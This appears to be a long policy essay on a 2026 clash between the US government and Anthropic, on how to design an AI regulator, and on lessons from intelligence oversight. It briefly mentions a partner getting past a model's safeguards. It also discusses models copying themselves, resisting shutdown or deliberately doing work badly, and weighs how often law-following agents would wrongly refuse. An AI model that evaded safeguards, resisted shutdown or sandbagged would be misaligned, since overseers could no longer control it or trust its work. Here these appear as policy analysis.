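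Patel disputes the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that AI is more like industrialisation because it has thousands of uses across the economy, not just one. Factories made terrible new weapons possible, but free countries did not respond by letting the state seize any factory it wanted. Anthropic also had competitors, so the government could get similar technology from a willing seller. Patel admits that the point about competitors would no longer hold if one company pulled far ahead of the rest.

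Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful states do to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that fear of a private superpower explains this case. A government that feared this would presumably worry about every leading AI company and ask Congress for new laws, but the US government singled out Anthropic and bought from its rivals.

Events have only partly matched Thompson's prediction. The government did try to punish Anthropic severely, but nine months later the company had neither given in nor collapsed, and its shares were publicly traded. Courts blocked the harshest measures, a possibility Thompson left out when he presented the choice as submission or destruction. His argument is about much more powerful AI, however, and a government might try harder to control a company that could rival its army.

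### Ending a contract and punishing a company

Ball's objection carries extra weight because he worked for the administration he criticises. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the Pentagon may insist on all lawful uses. But he finds the phrase odd, because missile contracts don't contain it and the administration would decide what is lawful until a court stopped it.

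Ball objects mainly to the punishment. The department could have cancelled the contract, and Lin also recognised that it was free to choose another supplier. Instead, Ball says, the government told a company to do business on its terms or face destruction. He compares Hegseth's announced ban on all commerce with the company to the sanctions America imposes on foreign enemies.

Ball also fears for American companies' reputation abroad. When he worked in government, he would tell foreign officials who distrusted Washington that they were really dealing with Microsoft, which was more stable. Chinese technology companies can't convincingly claim to be separate from their government, because people assume they serve it. If American companies must also serve the state, they lose this advantage.

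Some critics accused Anthropic's supporters of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen said that the people who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has argued for government oversight of frontier AI for years, replies that someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for safety and still object when he closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

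Wiblin is right that the two views are consistent, since someone can support safety tests without supporting every use of state power over AI companies. But cities give fire chiefs like the one in his example the power to close streets because other officials and courts can stop a corrupt one, so anyone who wants an AI regulator has to say who would stop it from abusing its power.

### When refusal counts as a risk

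Patel thinks a regulator's abuses would be hard to stop because the vocabulary of AI safety is so vague. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he lists terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", and imagines how a power-hungry official might use them. The official could block a model as manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, or call it a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If a developer trained a model to refuse unconstitutional orders, the official could call that an autonomy risk, although the term is supposed to mean the danger of AI acting outside human control.

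Patel therefore calls advocates of regulation, and Anthropic in particular, naive. The company has suggested the most advanced AI may eventually need oversight closer to that of nuclear energy or finance. Patel points out that officials were already using laws that have nothing to do with AI to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. He asks why anyone would give the same officials a law designed for controlling AI.

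The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports part of Patel's argument. He predicted in March that officials would describe a model's refusals as a threat to national security. In September the court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably do this, even if the developer meant no harm.

But the Pentagon was a customer, and a customer may reasonably reject a product that doesn't meet its needs. A regulator that blocked the same model would also take it away from hospitals, newspapers and everyone else who wanted it. Patel's examples about tariffs and surveillance are therefore more alarming, and the September ruling doesn't show that a court would accept them.

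A law could reduce the danger by defining autonomy risk as specific actions by a model, such as breaking into other systems, copying itself without permission or resisting a shutdown, and by excluding open refusals to do a task. Some cases would remain difficult, such as a model that pretends to help but deliberately does the work badly. Officials would have good reason to worry about this, whatever the task was.

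Fines are meant to make companies careful, and punishing companies for their models' politics would also undo that incentive. Patel accepts that companies in a race have trouble slowing down alone and that some regulation may be inevitable, but he says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse. People who fear accidents more than he does may accept a greater risk of abuse. Anthropic seems to be among them, since Amodei proposed in November, while the company was still suing the government, to give the government power to block models.

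### Would an AI law have made things worse?

Officials didn't need an AI law to put pressure on Anthropic. § 3252 grew out of a 2010 concern about attacks on military computer systems, and § 4713 is a general procurement law. Patel adds that a president can apply pressure through antitrust cases, permits for the power plants that data centres need, and government contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Opposing an AI regulator would leave all of these powers in place.

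This is a single case, involving an unusually bitter relationship between one company and one administration. It shows that a government can coerce an AI company without a regulator, but a new law creating one could give officials another way to do so. The military designation left Anthropic free to sell Claude to most of its other customers, whereas an agency that licensed models could stop it from selling to anyone. The Commerce Department's June order briefly had that effect on two of Anthropic's models.

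The two rulings suggest that the wording of a law matters a great deal. Officials relied on the same facts and much the same record in both courts, but they lost under the statute that requires an "adversary" and won under the one that covers "any person". The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, because different judges heard the cases and they also disagreed about retaliation, which doesn't depend on either statute's wording. But the D.C. Circuit did not reject Lin's reading of § 3252, and it gave the broader wording of § 4713 as its reason for reaching a different result.

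The Pentagon's win in one court also shows why a well-written AI law might not be enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once. Suppose officials can choose among several statutes, and each gives them an independent 30% chance of winning in court. With k statutes, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 30% for one statute, 51% for two and 66% for three. The 30% is invented, and real rulings influence one another, but an additional statute never lowers the chance of winning at least once.

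A new law would therefore protect companies only if it also limited the older laws. Congress could, for instance, forbid agencies to treat a supplier's openly stated terms as a security risk under any procurement statute, while leaving agencies free to buy elsewhere. Without such a provision, the new law's safeguards, however strict, would bind the AI regulator, but a secretary who wanted to punish a company could use § 4713 again.

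Procedural safeguards also depend on how courts treat violations. Both statutes required officials to take certain steps before designating Anthropic, and both times officials skipped some. Lin counted this against the government, but the D.C. Circuit excused it because it thought following the procedure would not have changed the Secretary's decision. On that reasoning, the more determined an official is to punish a company, the less the required procedure protects it. Congress could close this gap in an AI law by voiding any order issued before the company received notice and a chance to reply, with a short exception for real emergencies.

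## Legal limits on an AI regulator and on government's own use of AI

Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce block dangerous AI models, and in 2028 the Secretary blocks one that has been telling users the president's tariffs are a mistake. The Secretary says the model could aid hacking, because a rival company has shown the Secretary that users can trick it into finding flaws in other people's software. The order could be an honest precaution or retaliation for the criticism.

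The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

### An order from statute to court

The Secretary first needs a statute, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In June, officials relied on export control law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that nobody had previously enforced that law to control access to an AI model. The law was a poor fit. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question "exports" a model, since the user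 never receives its weights or code.

A law written for AI would settle that argument in the government's favour, because the developer in the example could no longer claim that Congress never meant officials to block models. In return, the developer would get a list of conditions that the Secretary must meet, as long as Congress also stopped the Secretary from sending an export control letter instead.

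The Secretary also needs evidence, and in June the two sides disagreed about what it showed. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the software flaws found this way were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

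A statute could require the agency to compare a model with those already on the market. Suppose the trick works on the accused model in three of 50 tries and on a popular rival in two of 50. An official could call the accused model 50% more dangerous, even though two equally risky models with five successes between them would give the accused model the higher count half the time. If the trick instead worked 300 times in 5,000 tries on the accused model and 200 times in 5,000 on the rival, equally risky models would produce so large a gap only a few times in a million.

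If the agency had to publish these numbers, outsiders could check them. The agency might refuse, arguing that the details would help criminals, which is sometimes true. A judge can read secret evidence in private, but the developer can't answer evidence that none of its lawyers has seen. The law should therefore let lawyers with security clearances read it.

The developer should also get notice and a hearing. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Kessler said that such letters, unlike decisions on export licences, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The government does not publish them either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A company that needs permission to sell chips abroad from the department that sends the letter might comply without telling anyone.

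Waiting for a hearing would be foolish if AI agents were already attacking hospitals. The law could let an emergency order take effect immediately and last for 14 days, during which the agency would have to hold the hearing. A second order should require a judge's permission, because otherwise the Secretary could keep reissuing the order on the same evidence and never hold a hearing.

A legal challenge may come too late for a court to rule on it. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a federal court to cancel the June order. Legion sued on the eleventh day, the government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never ruled on whether the order was legal. The government had relied on a similar change in an older case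 about files for 3-D printed guns, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), where it argued that the plaintiffs' claims were moot because the agency no longer regulated the files.

Even a short order can be expensive. If a model stays at the frontier for 120 days, an 18-day block takes up 15% of its best sales period. Courts can decide a dispute over an expired order if the plaintiff shows that the dispute is likely to recur and always ends too soon to litigate. Congress could make court review easier to get by allowing damages for an unlawful block, because a claim for money can continue after the order ends.

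The outcome also depends on how closely the judge examines the decision. Suppose the agency's record contains only the test with three successes in 50 tries.

| Standard of review | What the judge asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | Is the model too dangerous? | The developer wins |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the agency consider the relevant facts and explain its choice? | The developer probably wins if the agency ignored the rival model |
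| Reasonableness, with doubts resolved for the government | Could an official reasonably fear this risk? | The government may well win |
| Clear violation of the statute | Did the agency break a clear limit on its power? | The government wins unless it broke such a limit |

The second standard is usual under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The third resembles the D.C. Circuit's approach to Anthropic's supply chain case in September, as Steptoe describes it. The export control statute (reproduced on govinfo) exempts export control decisions from the Act's provisions on procedure and judicial review, so a company can bring constitutional claims but otherwise has little more than the fourth standard.

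This exemption predates the current export statute. ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under the previous statute as "final and unreviewable". In a more recent case, companies challenging export restrictions before Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit had to argue that the Commerce Department had broken "clear and mandatory" limits, and the court denied them a preliminary injunction in 2022. A one-sentence provision applying the Administrative Procedure Act to orders against AI models would therefore give developers considerable protection.

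### Independence from the president

The president can dismiss the Secretary in the example for any reason. For 90 years, Congress could instead protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to require that the president have a good reason, such as neglect of duty, to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress gave dozens of agencies similar protection.

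On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, after President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so officials who exercise it do so on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to remove them at will. Chief Justice John Roberts added that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

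Roberts's argument relies on elections, which Madison considered the primary control on government but not enough on their own. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that no provision of the Constitution addresses removal, and that the majority was unsettling a practice that began in 1887. She also criticised the majority's exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that ruling narrow, because the administration lost for not letting the official argue her case.

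An AI commission could hardly claim a comparable tradition. The Court also held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and blocking a company's model would clearly qualify. Therefore, a president could probably dismiss any commissioner who voted against a block.

Congress can still make dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes. For example, if a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and requires four votes for any block, at least one member of the other party must agree. If the president fires both members of that party, the remaining three cannot block anything until the Senate confirms someone else.

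But a commission that can't act also can't block a dangerous model. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed one of its members. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, they can release any model while it lacks a quorum, but if they need its approval first, they can't release any. The four-vote rule therefore suits orders to block a model much better than decisions to approve one.

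Congress could also require the agency to ask a judge for the block, as antitrust agencies do to stop a merger. Federal judges have life tenure, which *Slaughter* did not affect. They know little about AI and would need expert help, but they would only have to judge the agency's evidence, not run the tests themselves.

A body that only tests models and publishes its findings might keep some independence too, because it would not give anyone orders. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A testing office that reports to Congress might qualify, although the Court declined to define the limits of executive power.

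### Unclear laws and large powers

From 1984 to 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk" in an AI statute covers. A Secretary who interpreted that phrase to include political opinions could not expect a court to agree.

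*Loper Bright* is less useful in disputes about facts, such as whether a model can break into a bank. Congress can also expressly give an official broad discretion, for instance by letting the Secretary block any model whose risks "the Secretary finds unacceptable". The decision interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, so it is uncertain how much it applies to export controls, which are exempt from the Act's rules on judicial review.

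Donohue (2026) observes that courts have become less willing to defer to the government in areas related to national security, and expects the Act to play a larger role there. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic doesn't fit this trend, because the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour on national security grounds.

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political importance. The Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift electricity production away from coal. An agency that built a licensing system for all frontier models out of old export law would invite the same legal challenge. A new statute that plainly granted the power would satisfy the doctrine, so the doctrine mainly stops officials from regulating without Congress.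 The justices disagree about how far it applies to national security and foreign affairs.

A president who loses in court may still pursue the same goal under another law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. As the law firm Troutman explains, the ruling did not affect tariffs under other statutes, and he responded by imposing a global surcharge under one of them.

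The Court has also limited agencies' power to punish companies through in-house judges, as Accounting Today notes. An AI regulator might therefore have to prove its case to a jury before collecting some fines. Jury trials would make wrongful fines rarer, but would also delay fines meant to stop companies from racing.

### Is a model speech?

The developer in the example would probably also claim that the Secretary had violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have accepted parts of this argument for ordinary software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed but let the government restrict a program because of what it does. The program in that case unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

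Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, since no person reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. A model's answers look more like speech, but their legal status is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Users could still argue that they have a right to receive information, even if the model has no right to speak.

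If these claims succeed, the reason for an order becomes very important. *Corley* suggests that officials may block a model because it breaks into computers, but they would find it far harder to defend blocking one because it criticises tariffs. The real reason is difficult to establish. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon's measures. Lin had a memo in which an official openly complained about the company's statements to the press, but a more careful official would have left that out. Congress could require the agency to keep its communications with the White House about each order so that a judge could inspect them.

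Legion's lawsuit made a related argument from export law. It claimed that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the Treasury's sanctions statute exempts from controls. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this arguable, but Commerce acted under a different statute that lacks this exemption.

A broad speech right would also protect companies from safety rules. A developer required by law to publish its risk assessments can object that the government is compelling it to speak. xAI made a similar objection when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. People who want courts to protect models from political censorship therefore have reason to want a rule that distinguishes the opinions in a model's output from the model's ability to cause damage.

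### Congress after it has passed a law

Congress can supervise a regulator through its budget, subpoenas, reports and expiry dates. Cutting the budget is crude. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, a draft bill from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre. Withholding that funding because the Secretary abused a power would mostly punish the people who run the tests.

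Subpoenas are more precise but can be slow. If an official ignores one, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but that department works for the president. Congress can also sue. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after the president he had served left office.

Party control also matters, as Levinson and Pildes would predict. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. As the minority, they normally could not compel answers, but they will be able to from January. On election day Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested that his party would issue many subpoenas.

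Brian Mast, who released the chip licensing records in November, is an exception, a Republican investigating a Republican administration. Chip sales to China worry members of both parties, so he had more to gain than he would from an inquiry that helped only Democrats. Ambition within Congress can also hinder oversight. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. Madison expected politicians to defend their power, but he wanted them to defend it against the president.

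Expiry dates are a check that depends less on anyone choosing to investigate. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A permanent power to block models would survive as long as the president and 34 senators supported it. A power that lapsed after three years would need a majority in both chambers to continue, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. But a useful power would also lapse if Congress deadlocked.

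Reporting duties are a weaker check, but they don't require a vote. A statute could require the agency to send every blocking order and the evidence for it, within two days, to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. Members might ignore the reports, but an official who planned to use an order to punish a critic would have to expect at least one political opponent to read the evidence.

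### The states as rivals of the federal government

States can't cancel a valid federal order, so they would be little help to a developer that the Secretary had wrongly blocked. They help more when a federal regulator does too little. A state with its own safety law can investigate a company that has political allies in Washington, and its attorney general can sue federal officials who exceed their powers.

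President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 other states and the District of Columbia were among those who objected. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

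An executive order instructs federal employees and can't repeal a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue that state AI laws burden trade between states, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such cases harder to win. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, although most of the farms they affected were elsewhere.

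Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue on constitutional grounds that federal agencies may not preempt local authority over AI. They would treat conditions on federal funding as contracts that local governments may decline. Their framework draws partly on early modern Protestant political thought, and courts have not adopted it. A state that needs federal broadband money may also feel it has little choice but to accept the conditions.

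Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws three times since 2025. The Senate removed the first measure, a ten-year moratorium on those laws, and an attempt to override them through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The third attempt was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software industry groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised it.

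The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. In September Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but since then he and Trahan have disagreed about how many state laws to override.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argues that the country needs one national rule because fifty different state laws would slow companies down and help China. Another argument for a national rule is democratic. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone, and people in Texas then live under a rule written by California legislators they can't vote out.

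Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that states have been a "backstop" while Congress has stalled. Congress's record since 2025 supports his point about it, but states can be captured too. MacCleery writes that more than 150 lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI law, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Trahan's current proposal is roughly a national minimum that states may exceed. That would keep the backstop but not give companies a single set of rules. The three-year freeze would give them one temporarily. In the June draft, the federal audits would have expired with the freeze, so a developer that wanted to avoid fifty sets of rules would have had a reason to support renewing the audits along with the freeze.

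### Rules for the government's own AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal use of AI that is the main guidance for civilian agencies. It covers "high-impact" systems, which largely determine decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

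These requirements are sensible, but the president's own staff wrote them and can withdraw them. An agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and the guidance excludes national security systems. People harmed by an agency generally can't sue to enforce a White House memorandum. The guidance therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to restrain. A statute with the same requirements and a right to sue would be much stronger.

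The Constitution also usually requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes away their liberty or property. But as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe, such doctrines assume that a person made the decision. If an official can only repeat a model's score, there may be no reasoning for the affected person to challenge. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim because they could not check the secret algorithm that rated their work.

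Congress has also considered a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, that would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents objected that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy data that American investigators could not. That is a good reason to restrict data brokers too, but a weak reason to exempt the police, who, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

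The European Union has gone further on face recognition. Its AI Act generally bans police from using live biometric identification in public places. Police may still use it to look for missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one in advance. In an urgent case, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

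This gives an outsider the power to stop an abuse, which the American memorandum does not. But the ban covers only live identification. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on searching recorded footage to December 2027, although police can learn a great deal from footage of a past protest.

The Act also excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose the police and the domestic security service both want to use the same face recognition software on a railway station's cameras. The police need approval under the Act, but the security service doesn't if it uses the system only for national security. If the security service passes the software to the police for an ordinary investigation, the Act applies to that use.

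Member states insisted on the exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. An army also could not easily list its systems in a public register. But the exclusion means the Act constrains the most secretive agencies least. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to them. In 2020 the EU's highest court also ruled that governments ordering telephone companies to keep customers' records could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security.

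### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A government could also build legal limits into its AI systems. "Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. It warns of "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them. Soldiers and civil servants may go to prison for following an illegal order, but an AI agent that replaces them doesn't face that threat, so the paper would require government AI agents in particular to refuse illegal orders.

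The Pentagon called Claude a security risk. If Congress required the refusals, an agency could hardly apply that label to a product for obeying the law.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the law means. If the developer decides during training, a private company gets the power over the military that Hegseth objected to. If government lawyers decide, an administration could have them declare its orders legal, as happened with the bulk collection of telephone records. Courts are the best interpreters, but a case like *Chatrie* can take seven years, and an AI agent has to act sooner than that.

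The proposal is most convincing for violations that few lawyers would dispute. For example, an AI agent could refuse to help officers deport someone after a judge had forbidden the deportation. But lawyers still disagree about whether an agency may analyse location data it bought, and an agent that refused to do so would be deciding that legal question itself. It could instead carry out the instruction, record it and alert an inspector outside the agency.

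Another reason to keep the refusals narrow is that officials would soon want to switch the feature off if most refusals were mistakes. Suppose agents receive a million instructions a day, of which 100 are unlawful. If they refuse 90 of the unlawful instructions and 0.1% of the lawful ones, about 1,000 of their roughly 1,090 refusals will be mistakes.

Anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it, so an agency determined to break the law might be able to remove the model's refusals first. To detect this, someone outside the agency would have to test the copies it actually uses, including those on classified systems.

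## What the record of intelligence oversight shows

American intelligence agencies have had outside inspectors with access to classified systems for about fifty years. The inspectors' record is the closest thing to a long test of whether anyone can check a secretive, technical part of government.

The comparison with AI is fair in several respects. Intelligence agencies do work that few legislators understand, and they can keep evidence from the public for good reasons or bad ones. Their overseers get most of their information from the agencies themselves. After an attack, few politicians want to be remembered for refusing an agency's request.

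The record of intelligence oversight is a less fair comparison when an official gives an order to an AI company. A person whose emails the government reads usually never finds out, whereas a company knows when an official has blocked its model and can afford lawyers. The record is therefore a better guide to the government's own use of AI than to a regulator's open orders to companies. It also comes from one country and contains only the abuses that somebody eventually found.

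### The abuses that led to oversight

Until the 1970s almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies oversaw them. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat.

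In 1975 and 1976, the Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that three telegraph companies had secretly given the National Security Agency (NSA) millions of telegrams between 1947 and 1975. The tax authorities had kept files on more than 11,000 people and groups and started some tax investigations for political reasons. The FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Presidents of both parties had used the agencies against their critics.

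The committee met all four conditions drawn earlier from Madison's essays. It could demand documents, its hearings embarrassed officials into changing their conduct, its members gained from exposing abuses, and the president couldn't dismiss them. But it was temporary, and it existed only because of a burglary and a newspaper story.

Congress then created permanent oversight bodies. The Senate set up an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court that meets in secret. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court consists of eleven federal district judges selected by the Chief Justice and can end or limit surveillance under the act. Congress also gave agencies inspectors general, who investigate from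 within, and in 2004 it added the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes.

### Fourteen judges and one programme

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in October 2001, on the president's authority alone. The surveillance court first approved the collection in May 2006, and the government had to renew its request about every 90 days. By the summer of 2013, fourteen judges had approved it in 34 orders. No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed it until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leak.

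Each of the fourteen judges who approved the programme heard only from the government, read much the same application and knew that colleagues had already approved it, so their decisions weren't independent checks. If the decisions had been independent and each judge had had a 20% chance of rejecting the programme, the chance that all fourteen would approve it would have been only 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

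The court did enforce the programme's rules, but only after more than two years of violations, which it learned of from the government. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11%, met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the privacy rules had never worked effectively. For about six months he required the agency to get the court's approval before searching the records, except in emergencies.

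Congress's intelligence committees knew about the programme too, and most of their members supported it. Senator Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, opposed it. He told the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. In March 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't say so. He had the information and a motive to act, but a senator whose view is in the minority on a committee has no authority to stop a programme.

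The ordinary courts provided no check before the leak. In February 2013, the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. That June, Snowden leaked an order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records, so those customers could now sue.

Judges disagreed as soon as they heard from both sides. In December 2013 a judge in Washington held that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment, and eleven days later a judge in New York upheld it. In January 2014 the oversight board concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme had no sound basis in the statute. It also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference in stopping a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never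 authorised the programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and bulk collection ended in November.

The programme lasted about twelve years in secret and less than two and a half in public.

### Searching for Americans in a foreign database

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The surveillance court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time, and agencies don't need a warrant for each target. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024.

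When a target writes to an American, the American's messages can end up in the same database. The FBI can then search its part of the database for that American's name, email address or telephone number without asking a judge.

The FBI broke its own rules for these searches on a large scale. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous columnist Locke Step, reports that the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion. They included searches for information about people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The FBI said it made these searches before tightening its rules.

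The official count of FBI searches for Americans has fallen steeply since. The table combines ODNI's figures with those in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

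ODNI calls the last change a slight increase. The figures count unique search terms, so an email address that agents search for a hundred times counts once. But if agents run fifty searches together and one concerns an American, all fifty count.

Much of the fall came before Congress acted. The FBI had already changed its systems so that agents had to choose to search the Section 702 data, which earlier searches had included by default. In April 2024 Congress made this a legal requirement. It also required a written reason and approval from a supervisor or lawyer for each search, told the Justice Department to audit every search within 180 days, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The surveillance court had been complaining since 2018, and the law was due to expire, so the FBI already had reason to improve. The statistics can't show how much each pressure contributed.

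Reform may also have made FBI agents reluctant to make proper searches. The oversight board's staff raised this worry in April 2026, while reporting that the FBI had followed the search rules 98.5% of the time. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which favours keeping the programme, adds that such searches had helped stop several threats to lives and infrastructure.

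### The searches that nobody counted

The official figures left out one kind of search, in which analysts could filter the results of a broad query to pick out one person's messages, sometimes an American's. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected that the filters let analysts do this without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. It approved another year of surveillance anyway, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

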